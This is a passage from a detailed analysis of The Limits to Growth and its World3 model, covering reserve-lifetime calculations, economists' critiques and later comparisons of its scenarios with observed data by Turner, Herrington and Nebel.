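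To derive it, let *U* be the amount used per year at the start. After *t* years, yearly use is *U*e^(*rt*), and the total used by year *T* is *U*(e^(*rT*) − 1) ÷ *r*. The reserves equal *sU*, by the definition of *s*. They run out when the two amounts are equal, and *U* cancels, which leaves:

*T* = ln(*rs* + 1) ÷ *r*

For chromium, *s* = 420 and *r* = 0.026, so *rs* is 10.9, the logarithm of 11.9 is 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives 95 years. For petroleum, *s* is 31 and *r* is 0.039, which gives 20 years. The 48-year estimate for the standard run comes from the same formula, with 145 years' worth of resources and 4 percent growth. The last column repeats the calculation with five times the known reserves, to allow for new discoveries.

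| Resource | Static index (years) | Growth of use per year | Exponential index (years) | With five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,300 | 4.1% | 111 | 150 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |
| Iron | 240 | 1.8% | 93 | 173 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |

When reserves are large, the growth rate of consumption affects how long they last more than their size does. Coal has more than five times the static index of chromium but lasts only 16 years longer with growing use. Multiplying reserves by five can never add more than ln 5 ÷ *r* years, where *r* is the annual growth rate. That limit is 62 years for chromium and 41 for petroleum, and the actual gains are 59 and 30 years. Even with perfect recycling from 1970, annual demand for chromium would exceed the whole stock after about 235 years.

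Meadows and colleagues did not think real depletion would follow either index. They described a more detailed model of a single resource like chromium that included ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitutes. In this model, use rises and then falls in a bell-shaped curve, and mining practically stops after 125 years, when the last 5 percent of the ore has become too expensive to extract. Doubling the reserves extends that to 145 years.

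### Why readers took the table for a list of dates

A reserve is the part of a resource that people have found and can extract at a profit with current prices and technology. The total amount in the ground is much larger, partly because mining companies have little reason to pay to find ore they won't sell for fifty years. Reserves can grow even while people use them, when explorers find new deposits, better methods make poor ore worth mining, or the price rises. Thirty years of known oil therefore does not mean that oil will run out in thirty years. The fivefold column allows for some of this growth, but again as a single step.

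The Limits to Growth cites the table only to show that World3's assumption, that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, is optimistic. The table gives nineteen static indices, the number of years known reserves would last at constant use. Only those for coal and chromium exceed 250 years, and the median is 38. But World3's figure covers everything the world can ever extract, so it should be well above known reserves. If reserves were five times as large, eight of the nineteen resources would last more than 250 years at constant use, which makes the assumption look moderate. Errors in individual reserve figures do not change any of the runs, because the model does not use those figures.

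Still, the table was easy to misread. The graphs of World3 have no vertical scales and only a vague time axis, whereas the table gives a number of years for each metal and fuel. A reader who adds the exponential index to 1970 gets exhaustion dates of 1979 for gold, 1990 for petroleum and 1991 for copper. *The Limits to Growth* encouraged this reading by introducing the exponential index as the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth continues, and by stating that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the then-current rate of growth. The caveat that real availability depends on much more complicated factors appears only on the next page.

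The oil crises of the 1970s then lent some credibility to the projections, according to *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, a critical article in Reason. In France, people often claim that the report predicted the end of oil for 2000. The French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici writes on his website that this claim comes from the table's figure of about thirty years, which was not a forecast. The figure does not account for growth in oil use.

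Chapter 2 of *The Limits to Growth* does contain forecasts that can be held against the book, as long as readers keep the conditions attached. It forecast a "desperate land shortage before the year 2000", even with all possible land under cultivation, if each person continued to need 0.4 hectares of farmland and population growth stayed the same. It added that each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about thirty years.

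*The Limits to Growth* was bolder about minerals. It predicted that if demand kept growing exponentially, the great majority of the important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, around 2072, whatever one assumed about discoveries, technology, substitutes or recycling. As early signs, it cited the prices of mercury, which had risen 500 percent in twenty years, and lead, which had risen 300 percent in thirty. Unlike the indices, this price forecast does not depend on known reserves being all there is.

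## Objections to the model and the authors' replies

The Limits to Growth (1972) claims that if the world does not change course, growth in population and industry will end within a century, and that it will end in overshoot and collapse rather than a gradual slowdown. Critics have attacked both claims, often together, but an argument against one may not refute the other.

Few critics deny that growth ends eventually. Gordon (1976), a senior fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, calculated in *Limits to the Growth Debate* that 4 billion people increasing by 2 percent a year would become 48 billion by 2100 and 344 billion by 2200, so population growth has to slow. He called ultimate limits incontrovertible, but held that nobody had proved, or could prove, that strict physical limits were close. The dispute is about how near the limits are and what happens when the world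 reaches them.

### Technology that improves in steps

A month after the launch, Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) reviewed the book in the *New York Times* and called it "an empty and misleading work". Their main complaint was that the MIT team let needs and pollution grow exponentially without limit but let each technology improve only once, so in their view the team's assumptions had determined the result before the model was run. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker of Resources for the Future made a similar objection to the US Congress in 1973, saying that the team had biased its case by letting some things grow exponentially and others not.

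Passell and his co-authors said that every simulation ends in collapse. This is true of the runs in which growth continues, but not of those in which births and investment level off in 1975.

The figures from the standard run can be used to estimate how steady progress in resource efficiency would change the timing of the peak in industrial output. By the earlier calculation, output peaks when about 40 percent of the original resource is left, after the world has used another 145 years' worth at the 1970 rate. If output grows by 4 percent a year and the resources needed per dollar of output fall by a constant percentage each year, resource use grows at the difference between the two rates, *n*, and the peak comes after ln(1 + 145*n*) ÷ *n* years.

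| Yearly fall in resources per dollar of output | Growth of resource use | Years from 1970 to the peak | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 48 | 2018 |
| 1% | 3% | 56 | 2026 |
| 2% | 2% | 68 | 2038 |
| 3% | 1% | 90 | 2060 |
| 4% | 0% | 145 | 2115 |
| 5% | −1% | Never | – |

Progress of 1 or 2 percent a year delays the peak by one or two decades. Above about 4.7 percent, the world's total future resource use adds up to less than 145 years' worth, and this peak never comes. A single cut to a quarter in 1970 delays the peak by 32 years, to about 2050, which is longer than steady progress of 2 percent delays it. The steps that critics called stingy were therefore fairly generous over the first century. The critics are right that steady progress, unlike a single step, can remove the limit, but only if it is about as fast as the growth.

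The kind of technical progress also matters. Passell and his co-authors wrote that the best econometric estimates showed technical progress growing exponentially. They pointed out that a telephone company with the technology of 1900 would need 20 million operators to handle the calls of 1972. That kind of progress saves labour and so raises output per worker, which brings the limits closer unless resource use and pollution per unit of output also fall.

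A group at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit made the most thorough attack, in the book *Models of Doom* (1973). They concluded that the results were very sensitive to a few key assumptions, and that the MIT team had chosen those too pessimistically. The team replied in a paper, *A Response to Sussex*, which covers five areas of disagreement. They accused the critics of applying "micro reasoning to macro problems" and of misunderstanding or misrepresenting the team's arguments. They also complained that the critics had offered no alternative model and had not specified the technical advances and social changes that would accommodate continued growth.

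The complaint that critics offered no model of their own is weak, because anyone can show that a conclusion depends on an assumption without building a replacement. The request for precise terms is fair, because "technology will solve it" can mean progress of 1 percent a year or 5 percent, and in the table the lower rate leads to a peak in 2026 while the higher rate leads to no peak.

The team also doubted that progress could go on at a steady rate. One reason was that removing the last part of any pollutant costs more and more, as at the sugar plant. Another was the view that hunger, oil depletion and climate change are symptoms of one problem, material growth in a finite world. Dennis Meadows credits this view to Forrester in Great Transition Initiative's *Growing, Growing, Gone*. On that view, a technology that relieves one symptom lets growth continue until another appears. Several of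 the 1972 runs behave this way, but only because the other technologies in them have stopped improving.

The objection defeats the statement that growth "will certainly stop within the next century". That statement holds only if resource use and pollution per unit of output fall much more slowly than output grows, and World3 provides no evidence on whether they do.

### Prices and substitutes

World3 has no prices, and Passell and his co-authors blamed this for its gloomy treatment of resources. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or switch to something cheaper, recyclers collect more, and mining companies search harder. Gordon listed the lack of prices among the faults that made the study's scientific foundations look even weaker after four years.

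Part of this objection is mistaken. World3 puts all ores and fuels into one stock, so its industry can replace any of them with any other at no cost, which is more substitution than real markets allow. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil criticised this lumping because liquid oil is limited but has many substitutes, while phosphate rock is immensely plentiful and has none.

World3 also has something like a price signal, since mining takes a larger share of capital as the stock runs down. But the simulated industry does not respond by using less ore per unit of output. It would gain little if it did, because mining's share of capital depends only on how much of the resource is left, not on how much the world extracts. With 30 percent left, half of all industrial capital goes to mining, and total capital shrinks by 1.3 percent a year. If recycling cut the need for new ore to a quarter, each $100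 of factories should need $25 of mining equipment instead of $100. Mining would then take a fifth of all capital, and total capital would grow by 2.2 percent a year. World3 keeps the share at one half even then. This flaw exaggerates the industrial decline in any run where people learn to use less of the resource.

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, put the whole argument in the form economists use. In his model, output depends on labour, capital, land and a flow of natural resources, with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Population grows by 1 percent a year on a fixed amount of land, and the flow of resources shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. Without technical progress, income per head falls by about 0.3 percent a year. With progress at a rate *h*, income per head grows as long as:

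*h* > (1 − 0.6 − 0.2) × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

Productivity in rich countries had historically grown by 1 to 2 percent a year, several times as fast as needed. One change to the model turns decline into endless growth.

The equation behind this result, the Cobb-Douglas production function, makes substitution very easy. With a weight of 0.1 on resources, cutting the resource flow by 99 percent lowers output by only 37 percent, because labour and capital can replace nearly all of the lost resources. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, equals 1 in this equation. If it is below 1, each unit of output requires some minimum amount of the resource, so without new technology output eventually shrinks as fast as the resource flow. World3 allows much less substitution than Cobb-Douglas, so their results differ as one would expect.

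Nordhaus lists four "lethal conditions", any of which leads to stagnation or worse if technology does not improve: a resource with no good substitute, land with no good substitute, a population that grows whenever incomes rise, and pollution that builds up towards a catastrophic threshold. He writes that even a perfect price system could not prevent decline under one of these conditions, since prices can signal absolute scarcity but cannot remove it. He concludes that the dispute is empirical and that critics would have gone too far if they had called the pessimistic scenario impossible.

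Nordhaus's own evidence favours the optimists, at least for fuels and minerals. Relative to wages, US coal and oil prices fell by a factor of five or more between 1880 and 1970, and the four major metals he studied also became cheaper over the century. Most of these prices stopped falling after 1970. He also estimated how much slower the economy would grow up to 2050 than if resources stayed as cheap as in 1980. Fuels, minerals, land, global warming and local pollution together reduced growth by 0.31 percentage points a year, with fuels accounting for half. Income per head would still grow, by about 1.3 percent a year instead of 1.6.

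Two economists who commented on the paper largely agreed with it but added cautions. Robert Stavins cited theoretical work by Robert Pindyck in which the price of a resource falls while discovery and technology improve, then rises as new deposits become harder to find. Margaret Slade had found this U-shape in the prices of many resources, so a century of falling prices does not guarantee that they will keep falling. Martin Weitzman argued that spending on pollution control understates its true cost, perhaps by a factor of two or three, because part of the cheapest response to pollution may be to produce less. Like Nordhaus, he thought a modest slowdown was the most likely outcome, but with a wider margin of error.

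The economist Julian Simon went further and denied that resources are a fixed stock. In *The Ultimate Resource* he argued that people create resources by finding uses for raw materials. From the 1500s on, people worried about running short of timber for ships, until shipbuilders turned to iron and then steel. He thought copper would never run out, because as it gets scarcer its price rises, and people find more, recycle more, use less and eventually replace it. The argument is strong for materials, because people want the ship or the wire rather than the wood or copper in it. But it assumes that a substitute exists and will arrive in time, which past successes make likely but don't prove. Passell and his co-authors expected nuclear fusion to provide virtually unlimited energy within fifty years, but fifty years later, in 2022, no power station ran on it.

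Pollution is a harder case because nobody owns the air, so no price rises as it fills up. Nordhaus illustrated his fourth condition with carbon dioxide. Suppose that doubling the concentration, which would add about 600 billion tons of carbon, were catastrophic, and that nature removes the excess over roughly 120 years, or 5 billion tons a year. About two thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, so the world could emit at most 7.5 billion tons a year, a quarter more than it did in 1992. Without cuts in emissions per unit of output, economic output would have to stop growing at about that point. He stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic, but they imply the same kind of limit that World3 has. Stavins added that many kinds of air and water pollution first rise and then fall as countries get richer, while carbon dioxide emissions had so far only risen. Kneese and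 Ridker had mentioned carbon dioxide as a possible firm long-term limit in their 1973 testimony.

Robert Solow, an economist and vocal early critic of the book, softened his view in 2009. He said that after thirty years the situation might have changed, and that it would probably become more important to deal with how growth, resources and environmental constraints depend on one another. World3's lack of prices is a good reason to reject the standard run's account of how growth ends, in which mining absorbs the world's capital, but a poor reason to dismiss the runs in which pollution ends growth.

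### Equations without data

Nordhaus subtitled his 1973 review of Forrester's *World Dynamics* "Measurement Without Data". An economist who wants to know how income affects births would normally collect figures for many countries and years, fit a curve to them, and report its margin of error. Forrester drew such curves largely from judgement. The MIT team gathered more evidence, especially on population, but Nordhaus says it never estimated its equations statistically either. He also says the team ignored standard economic definitions and invented its own. Hayes finds no statistical analysis of the errors in the model's constants, and describes the team as casual about data and openly hostile to statistical methods.

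World3's private definitions led to a dispute over one of its figures. *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 update, proposes a stable world with industrial output of $350 a person, where people would live about as comfortably as the average European in 1990. Nordhaus took industrial output to mean national income, compared it with the rich-country average of about $20,000, and concluded that the figure was too low by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows replied that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted that to a national income of about $1,900, still too low by a factor of 11, and noted that the model has no variable for consumer goods. Nordhaus's own reading is also doubtful, because World3 counts food and services separately from industrial output, so the $350 was never meant to be a whole income. The figure can't be checked against statistics while a leading economist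 and the project's director disagree about what it measures.

Nordhaus praises the documentation of the original model as extremely careful, but he had to work out the 1992 changes from a computer program the team sent him. *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a chapter of a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, quotes a critic who blamed the Club of Rome for pressing the modellers to publish the book before the technical volume was ready.

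According to Hecox's *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976), Forrester ran World2 from 1900 to 1970 to make sure that it followed history. World3 also follows history over that period, but this is little evidence for the decline it projects. In the standard run, 95 percent of the resource remains in 1970, and up to then mining has taken a constant 5 percent of industrial capital. The steep part of the extraction curve, which causes industry to decline, has not yet taken effect. A curve that stayed flat until 20 percent remained would have matched those seventy years just as well.

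Forrester had already answered the general charge in *World Dynamics*. He wrote that he should use his model for recommendations because he had more confidence in it than in any other he knew, and he invited anyone with a better one to present it in the same explicit detail. This reply has some merit, because governments make decisions about the next fifty years whether or not good data exist, and a written guess is easier to correct than an unwritten one. Donella Meadows was more specific in 1982. She had great confidence in the basic qualitative conclusions about instability and nearly as much in the structure of the feedback loops. She described some of the numbers as well-known physical or biological constants, some as statistics likely to change, and some as "pure guesses" that might be right only to within a factor of ten.

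Her ranking is reasonable, but it does not support a claim about what must happen within a hundred years, since a date depends on the numbers. How much rigour a model needs also depends on how people want to use it. Hayes recalls that Forrester advised a congressional committee in the 1970s to curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Advice that could do so much harm needs better support than a plausible diagram. Hayes contrasts World3, which a dozen people built in a year or two, with climate models, which rest on known physics, decades of measurements and the work of hundreds of scientists. He thinks the book's message about exponential growth is worth hearing, but calls the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument", which is a fair judgement of its evidence.

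### Sensitivity and the claim of collapse

On the day *The Limits to Growth* was launched, Kneese and Ridker wrote in the *Washington Post* that its results were very sensitive to assumptions about uncertain and poorly defined relationships. In a passage Gordon quotes, they added that any reflection of reality in the model soon fades while the computer "keeps right on charting precise lines for nearly 150 years". The World3 team held that the pattern of overshoot and collapse persists even when the numbers change. In 1992 it wrote that it had tried thousands of runs over the years and that this had been "by far the most frequent outcome".

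Both can be right, as the two equations for industrial capital show. If the reinvested share of output, the capital-output ratio and the life of factories each change by a tenth in the direction that helps growth, capital grows by 7 percent a year instead of 3.9, and output peaks around 2004 by the same rough method as before. If they each change by a tenth the other way, capital grows by 1.1 percent a year and output peaks around 2056. Errors of this size, which nobody could have detected in 1972, therefore move the peak by about fifty years. Output still falls after the peak in both cases, because extraction costs rise steeply as the stock runs down, whatever these three values are. Only a change in the extraction curve, the size of the stock or the progress of technology could remove the decline.

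Counting runs does not show how robust the decline is, because the modellers choose which runs to make. A thousand runs that all assume limited technology will share the result of that assumption. Passell and his co-authors noticed that Forrester's *World Dynamics* had a scenario without collapse, in which crowding reduces population growth to zero before pollution, hunger or depletion takes over. *The Limits to Growth* does not discuss that scenario. In World3, they write, crowding raises the birth rate and pollution is harder to control. They called this fudging. They did not prove that, but the difference between the models shows that the decline was less robust than the book suggested.

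Nordhaus drew another argument about sensitivity from the mathematics of chaos. He built a model with only workers, output and births. When its two production constants are both 3.5, output rises and falls regularly. When they are 4.0 and 4.1, output fluctuates without any pattern, and even a tiny difference in starting values changes its whole later path. He concluded that modellers should be humble about far more complicated systems. The example proves that such models can be chaotic, but not that World3 is. It is a stronger objection to forecasts for particular years, which the World3 team had disclaimed, than to claims about the general shape of the curves.

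His critique mainly concerns whether growth ends and barely addresses collapse. He says in a footnote that he has mostly ignored the "fascination" with overshooting, which he considers unsurprising in a system with so many equations. In his simple model, a world without technical progress suffers a dismal but gradual decline, losing about 27 percent of its income per head in a century. The model cannot overshoot because it has no delays and no damage that feeds back on the limits. Refuting the claim that growth must end would make the question of collapse unimportant, but if growth does reach a limit, his equations do not show how the world would behave there.

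Stavins identified one class of cases where overshoot and collapse might really happen. Some species can recover only above a minimum population, because below it too few animals find mates to make up for losses to predators and disease. Hunting that pushes them below this level leads to extinction even if the hunting then stops. The passenger pigeon died out although hunters did not shoot every last bird. Stavins thought that such resources are at risk because of how people manage them. A mine's owner can profit from saving some ore for later, but a fishing crew that leaves fish in the sea leaves them for its competitors. He presented this as a narrow exception to Nordhaus's critique, and it is narrower than what the team claimed. It still shows that overshoot and collapse do occur where growth continues past a threshold that nobody sees and the damage cannot be undone.

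On this account, collapse is possible but depends on particular conditions. The standard run's steep decline does not follow if a limit recovers or if costs rise early enough for people to respond.

### One world without rich and poor

World3 has one population, one industry and one average income, so its equations treat a world where everyone eats just enough the same as one where half the people have plenty and the other half starve. Gordon called this a cardinal defect, because birth rates, incomes, resource use and the capacity to innovate differ so much between rich and poor countries. He thought population growth could trap South Asia and tropical Africa in poverty, while in most other places changing tastes would matter more than physical limits. The economist Wilfred Beckerman, whom Nordhaus quotes, wrote that the important environmental problems for three quarters of humanity were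 local ones such as unsafe water and poor sanitation, and that the surest cure was to become rich.

Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel took up the point in the Club of Rome's next report, *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974), which divided the world into ten regions. Gordon judged it a major technical advance, though it too left out plausible technical change. A model with a single global average cannot show one region collapsing before another, helping another, or learning from a disaster elsewhere before its own begins.

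Scientists at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina made the most radical criticism. Led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera, they built a Latin American World Model, published in English in 1976 as *Catastrophe or New Society?* They argued that the catastrophe the MIT team placed in the future was already daily life for the two thirds of humanity living in poverty, and that the limits that mattered were social and political. Their model searches for the allocation of labour and capital that maximises life expectancy, rather than projecting current trends. It assumes an egalitarian society that produces food, housing, health care and education for need rather than profit. In its results, better living conditions lower birth rates without population control, and the developing world can meet everyone's basic needs shortly after 2000.

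In 1981, Dennis Meadows contrasted the Bariloche model's search for a preferred future with his own team's attempt to project existing trends. In a 1982 review, Donella Meadows and two other modellers wrote that both groups called their work "normative" but meant different things. The MIT team identified outcomes to avoid, while the Argentine team specified a society to aim for. Gilberto Gallopín, one of the Bariloche modellers, later agreed.

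The two results are compatible. World3 estimates what happens if people keep their present habits, and the Bariloche model shows what they could achieve with quite different ones. The Bariloche model does not show that people will make those changes, and many members of the Club of Rome, which had helped to sponsor the work, found its politics too radical. The MIT team did not show that people would adopt its own remedy either. Passell and his co-authors remarked that a world too timid to require filters on smokestacks would hardly agree to shut down factories. The sociologists Peter Taylor and Frederick Buttel traced the problem to the method. Forrester had designed system dynamics for companies, where a manager can see the whole system and change the rules. The world has no such manager, so the team could appeal only to everyone's conscience or to an authority that did not exist.

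Henry Wallich, an economist at Yale, warned that stopping growth too early would condemn billions of people to permanent poverty. World3's stabilized run partly meets this objection, because average income levels off at three times what the world average was when the book was written. But the model tracks only average income, so it cannot show whether any of the increase would reach the poor.

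## How the scenarios compare with observed data

In the 1970s, critics could only argue about World3's assumptions, because there was not yet any data to check its projections against. More than fifty years have now passed, and several researchers have compared the model's curves with world statistics.

### Thirty years of data against the 1972 runs

In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner, then a researcher at Australia's science agency CSIRO, compared three of the twelve 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000 on the eight variables in the book's graphs. The three were the standard run, the run that combines all the technologies, and the stabilized world. He left out earlier years because the MIT team had used data from them to set up the model. Many of the statistics are in different units from World3's, so he scaled each series to match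 the model in a starting year, usually 1970, and compared how the two changed from there.

The standard run matched the observed data best overall. In 2000 its industrial output per person was within 15 percent of the observed figure, and its food per person was within about 5 percent. The other two runs, technology and stabilized world, had much more food per person than was observed. The technology run also overestimated services, by 35 percent when measured by electricity use per person and by 80 percent when measured by literacy. The stabilized world run had about a quarter fewer people than the real world.

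The standard run's population also matched the data closely, but partly because two errors cancelled out. Real birth and death rates both fell faster than the model's. The technology run matched population even better and also got birth rates right.

Turner repeated the exercise in 2012 with forty years of data. According to Nebel and colleagues, the 2012 paper also linked the model's resource decline to oil, because producers were getting less and less energy back for each unit they spent on extraction. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), Turner again found that the standard run "aligns well" with the updated figures.

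Turner pointed out that such a comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model. The stabilized run he chose is the less strict one, in which couples have perfect birth control from 1975 and want two children on average. The world did not change that way, so the poor match was to be expected and doesn't count against World3. The technology run likewise assumes that the world cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters. Only the standard run assumes roughly what people did, so it is the only one of the three that could test the equations.

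### Four scenarios of the revised model

The best-known comparison is Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021). Herrington, who worked at the accounting firm KPMG, used four scenarios from the 2004 edition of World3. Business as usual (BAU) is the later version of the standard run, and BAU2 doubles its resources. Comprehensive technology (CT) adds unusually fast technical progress to BAU2, and the stabilized world (SW) adds a change in values and policies starting in 2002. She included BAU2 because resources, especially fossil fuels, had turned out more plentiful than the 1972 book assumed, and because its collapse through pollution resembles climate change.

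Her data cover ten variables, mostly from 1990 up to a final year between 2015 and 2020. She used the same measures of fit as Turner:

- The value difference is the gap between the model and the data in the final year, as a percentage of the data.
- The rate-of-change difference compares how much each moved over the last five years. If the real figure rose by 2 and the model's rose by 1, the difference is −50 percent.
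- The normalized root mean square difference summarises the whole period. It squares the gap at each five-year point, averages the squares, takes the square root and divides by the average observed value. If the data read 80, 100 and 120 and the model gives 84, 105 and 114, the result is about 5 percent.

Herrington counted a match when the gap was at most 20 percent on the first or third measure, or at most 50 percent on the second. She published percentage gaps rather than raw values, so the table converts her value differences to a scale on which the observed figure is 100. Where she used several data series for one variable, the table gives each result or the range.

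| Variable | Observed | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 89 |
| Birth rate | 100 | 83 | 90 | 90 | 78 |
| Death rate | 100 | 115 | 108 | 106 | 111 |
| Food per person | 100 | 85 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Industrial output per person | 100 | 89 or 103 | 93 or 113 | 94 or 113 | 91 or 102 |
| Services per person | 100 | 105–109 | 110–113 | 110–113 | 118–122 |
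| Pollution | 100 | 80 or 164 | 80 or 165 | 80 or 164 | 81 or 168 |
| Resources left | 100 | 85–115 | 85–115 | 85–116 | 85–116 |
| Human welfare | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Ecological footprint | 100 | 115 | 119 | 118 | 113 |

(Human welfare in the model corresponds to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The ecological footprint estimates how much land people need for what they consume and for absorbing their waste.)

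Apart from pollution, most gaps from the observed data are under 20 percent in every scenario, including the two that end in collapse and the one that never declines. Herrington ranked the scenarios by counting how often each was the closest fit, giving each tied scenario a point. CT scored 7, BAU2 6, BAU 4 and SW 3. No scenario fitted food or the ecological footprint.

She found that BAU2 and CT fitted the data best and SW worst, but the differences were often small, and she could not distinguish BAU2 from CT using the data. Many of the curves only diverge after about 2020. In both BAU2 and CT, growth stops within a decade or so of her article, followed by collapse in BAU2 and a moderate decline in CT.

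The ranking is fragile. All four scenarios scored a point on pollution and resources because their curves fitted about equally well. CT leads BAU2 because of human welfare, where the two curves are about one percent apart but only CT's rate-of-change difference (−40 percent, against −62 for BAU2) was within the limit. Herrington warned that the next year's figures could remove that advantage. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), the master's thesis behind the article, she wrote under her earlier name that a few more years of data could even reverse the result. She had expected BAU to fit best and reported that it did not, so at least the ranking doesn't come from her expectations.

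Turner could tell his scenarios apart and Herrington could not because Turner's had more time to diverge. The 1972 runs, which Turner used, introduce their technologies and policies mostly from 1975, so by 2000 they had been diverging for 25 years. In the 2004 edition, which Herrington used, SW departs from the others only in 2002, and CT lowers pollution emissions by just 10 percent between 2000 and 2020, so the four scenarios are nearly the same for most of the period Herrington studied.

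One of her comparisons also looks wrong. She writes that BAU and BAU2 have the same resource curve, because both start at 1 in 1900. But if each curve shows the share of its own stock that remains, a world with twice the stock and similar use has used up half as large a share. The rough method used earlier for the standard run, with use growing at 4 percent a year, gives about 47 percent left in 2015 under BAU and 74 percent under BAU2. The resource curve should have been the clearest difference between these two scenarios, but it doesn't distinguish them in her test.

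### Refitting the model to the data

Some researchers have changed the model's numbers to fit the data better, rather than asking which existing scenario fits best. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, recalibrated the 2004 edition to data for 1995 to 2012. According to Herrington, they found that the world had spent more on reducing pollution, raising farm yields and providing services than BAU2 assumes. They did not run the adjusted model into the future, so their result doesn't show whether the extra spending is enough to prevent a decline.

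In 2023, Nebel and colleagues adjusted 35 of World3's parameters to fit observed data, starting from the BAU2 values. For each parameter, a program ran World3 with values from half to one and a half times the starting figure and kept the settings with the lowest total error. It then repeated the search with a narrower range, or a wider one if the best value lay at the edge. The team measured error with the same normalized root mean square difference, applied to eight variables over about fifty years (thirty for services), and gave population the most weight.

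The total error fell from 0.332 for BAU to 0.272 for the refitted model, an improvement of 18 percent. Most of the improvement came from industrial output, pollution and services. Food and resources fit slightly worse than in BAU, and the error for human welfare doubled. Some of the remaining errors are large. Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates rather than levels for food, industry and three other variables, and the error of 1.1 for food means that the refitted model typically missed the yearly growth of food by more than the average growth itself.

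In the refitted run, population and food peak higher and a few years later than in BAU. Industrial output also peaks higher, but earlier. Pollution peaks about fifty years later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that peak is higher or lower. Resource depletion still causes the collapse, which Nebel and colleagues place between 2024 and 2030. As *The Limits to Growth* did in 1972, they advise against drawing conclusions from the curves after the peaks.

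Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people who work rises from 75 percent to an impossible 102 percent. The time needed to develop urban and industrial land drops from ten years to about six months. The average delay before pollution does harm grows from 20 years to 116, so pollution from 1970 would take effect around 2086. The paper also reports a sevenfold increase in the lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to 15.2, but Wolfram's list for the 2004 edition gives the old value as 14 years. If 14 is right, the increase is only 9 percent.

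A search like this can change any parameter to reduce the error, whether or not the new value makes sense, and parameters can offset each other, as birth and death rates did in Turner's comparison. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that different starting values and weights led to different sets of parameters, and that a better solution may exist. They take the fact that all their variants end in overshoot and collapse as a sign of robustness. But the search adjusted constants within the same equations, and the changed values they list don't include the extraction curve, which makes industry decline when resources run low. Refitting the other parameters around that curve can move the peak but is unlikely to remove it.

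They also rank the two main scenarios in the opposite order from Herrington. BAU fits slightly better, with a total error of 0.332 compared with 0.347 for BAU2. Two careful comparisons of the same model with much the same data therefore disagree on whether the world is heading for a resource shortage or a pollution crisis, and the margins are small in both.

### What stands in for pollution and resources

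These disagreements come largely from the two variables that cause the collapse in World3, persistent pollution and nonrenewable resources. No statistic exists for either, so every comparison needs proxies. The other variables are easier to measure, since countries count their people and food supply in kilocalories is close to the model's food variable.

Herrington measured pollution by the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and the amount of plastic that people throw away. Pollution in the BAU scenario is 20 percent too low by one measure and 64 percent too high by the other. Neither measures exactly what pollution represents in World3, which is damage to crops and human health. If toxic pollutants fell while carbon dioxide rose, or the reverse, the model's single pollution figure would have no correct real-world value.

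How researchers handle carbon dioxide data can also change the result. The air contained 297 parts per million in 1900, before most industrial emissions, and Herrington subtracted that amount because World3's scenarios put pollution at zero in 1900. Nebel and colleagues used the yearly growth rate of the concentration and mention no such subtraction. In 2019, the concentration was about 410 parts per million and rising by about 2.5 a year, so the total was growing by about 0.6 percent a year and the part above the 1900 level by about 2.2 percent. A model whose pollution starts near zero would have to slow pollution growth drastically to match the lower rate, which could explain much of the 116-year delay. Nebel and colleagues suggest that their choice of carbon dioxide may explain the late pollution peak.

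All the main comparisons use fossil fuels to represent resources. Turner and Herrington took high and low expert estimates of the coal, oil and gas in the ground in 1900 and subtracted what the world had produced since. Herrington's highest estimate of what remains is about 35 percent above her lowest, so a scenario can be far off and still fall within that range. The submitted draft of her article, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021), also included a series for 21 metals, but the published version leaves it out.

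Adding up coal, oil and gas also assumes that each can replace the others. Turner explained that the scarcest resource sets the limit if resources cannot replace each other, and the total sets it if they can. World3 and the comparisons both assume that they can, so the comparisons cannot detect a shortage of one particular metal. They also cannot detect the opposite error, in which the remaining stock of a fuel no longer matters because sunlight or wind has replaced it.

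Pasqualino and colleagues conclude that the model's assumptions about resources and persistent pollution are hard to settle with available data. Nebel and colleagues agree that these two sectors are the hardest to compare with data, and say this makes the timing of the peak unreliable.

### How hard it is to match a smooth curve

Most of the variables rose or fell steadily over these decades, and a very simple method can follow such a trend. In 1970 the world had 3.6 billion people, and 2.1 percent growth added about 76 million a year. Extending that yearly increase in a straight line gives 7.4 billion for 2020, about 5 percent below the UN's estimate of 7.8 billion. BAU2 and CT are also 5 percent too low, and BAU is 6 percent too low.

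World3 also avoids the simple mistake of assuming that population would keep growing by 2.1 percent a year. At that rate, the population would have passed 10 billion by 2020, about 30 percent too many. The model's birth rates fall, as real ones did. But a straight line with no theory behind it matches population as well as the scenarios do, so their close match is weak evidence for the rest of the model. The later edition also had less to predict, because its authors recalibrated the model around 1990 and Herrington's data mostly start there.

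A good fit would be stronger evidence for a scenario if the variable had changed direction, or if the scenarios' projections for it already differed. Turner's comparison includes some variables whose projections differed, since the technology scenario overestimated food and services by a wide margin. None of the comparisons up to 2021 includes a clear peak in industry, food or population.

### Whether the turn has appeared

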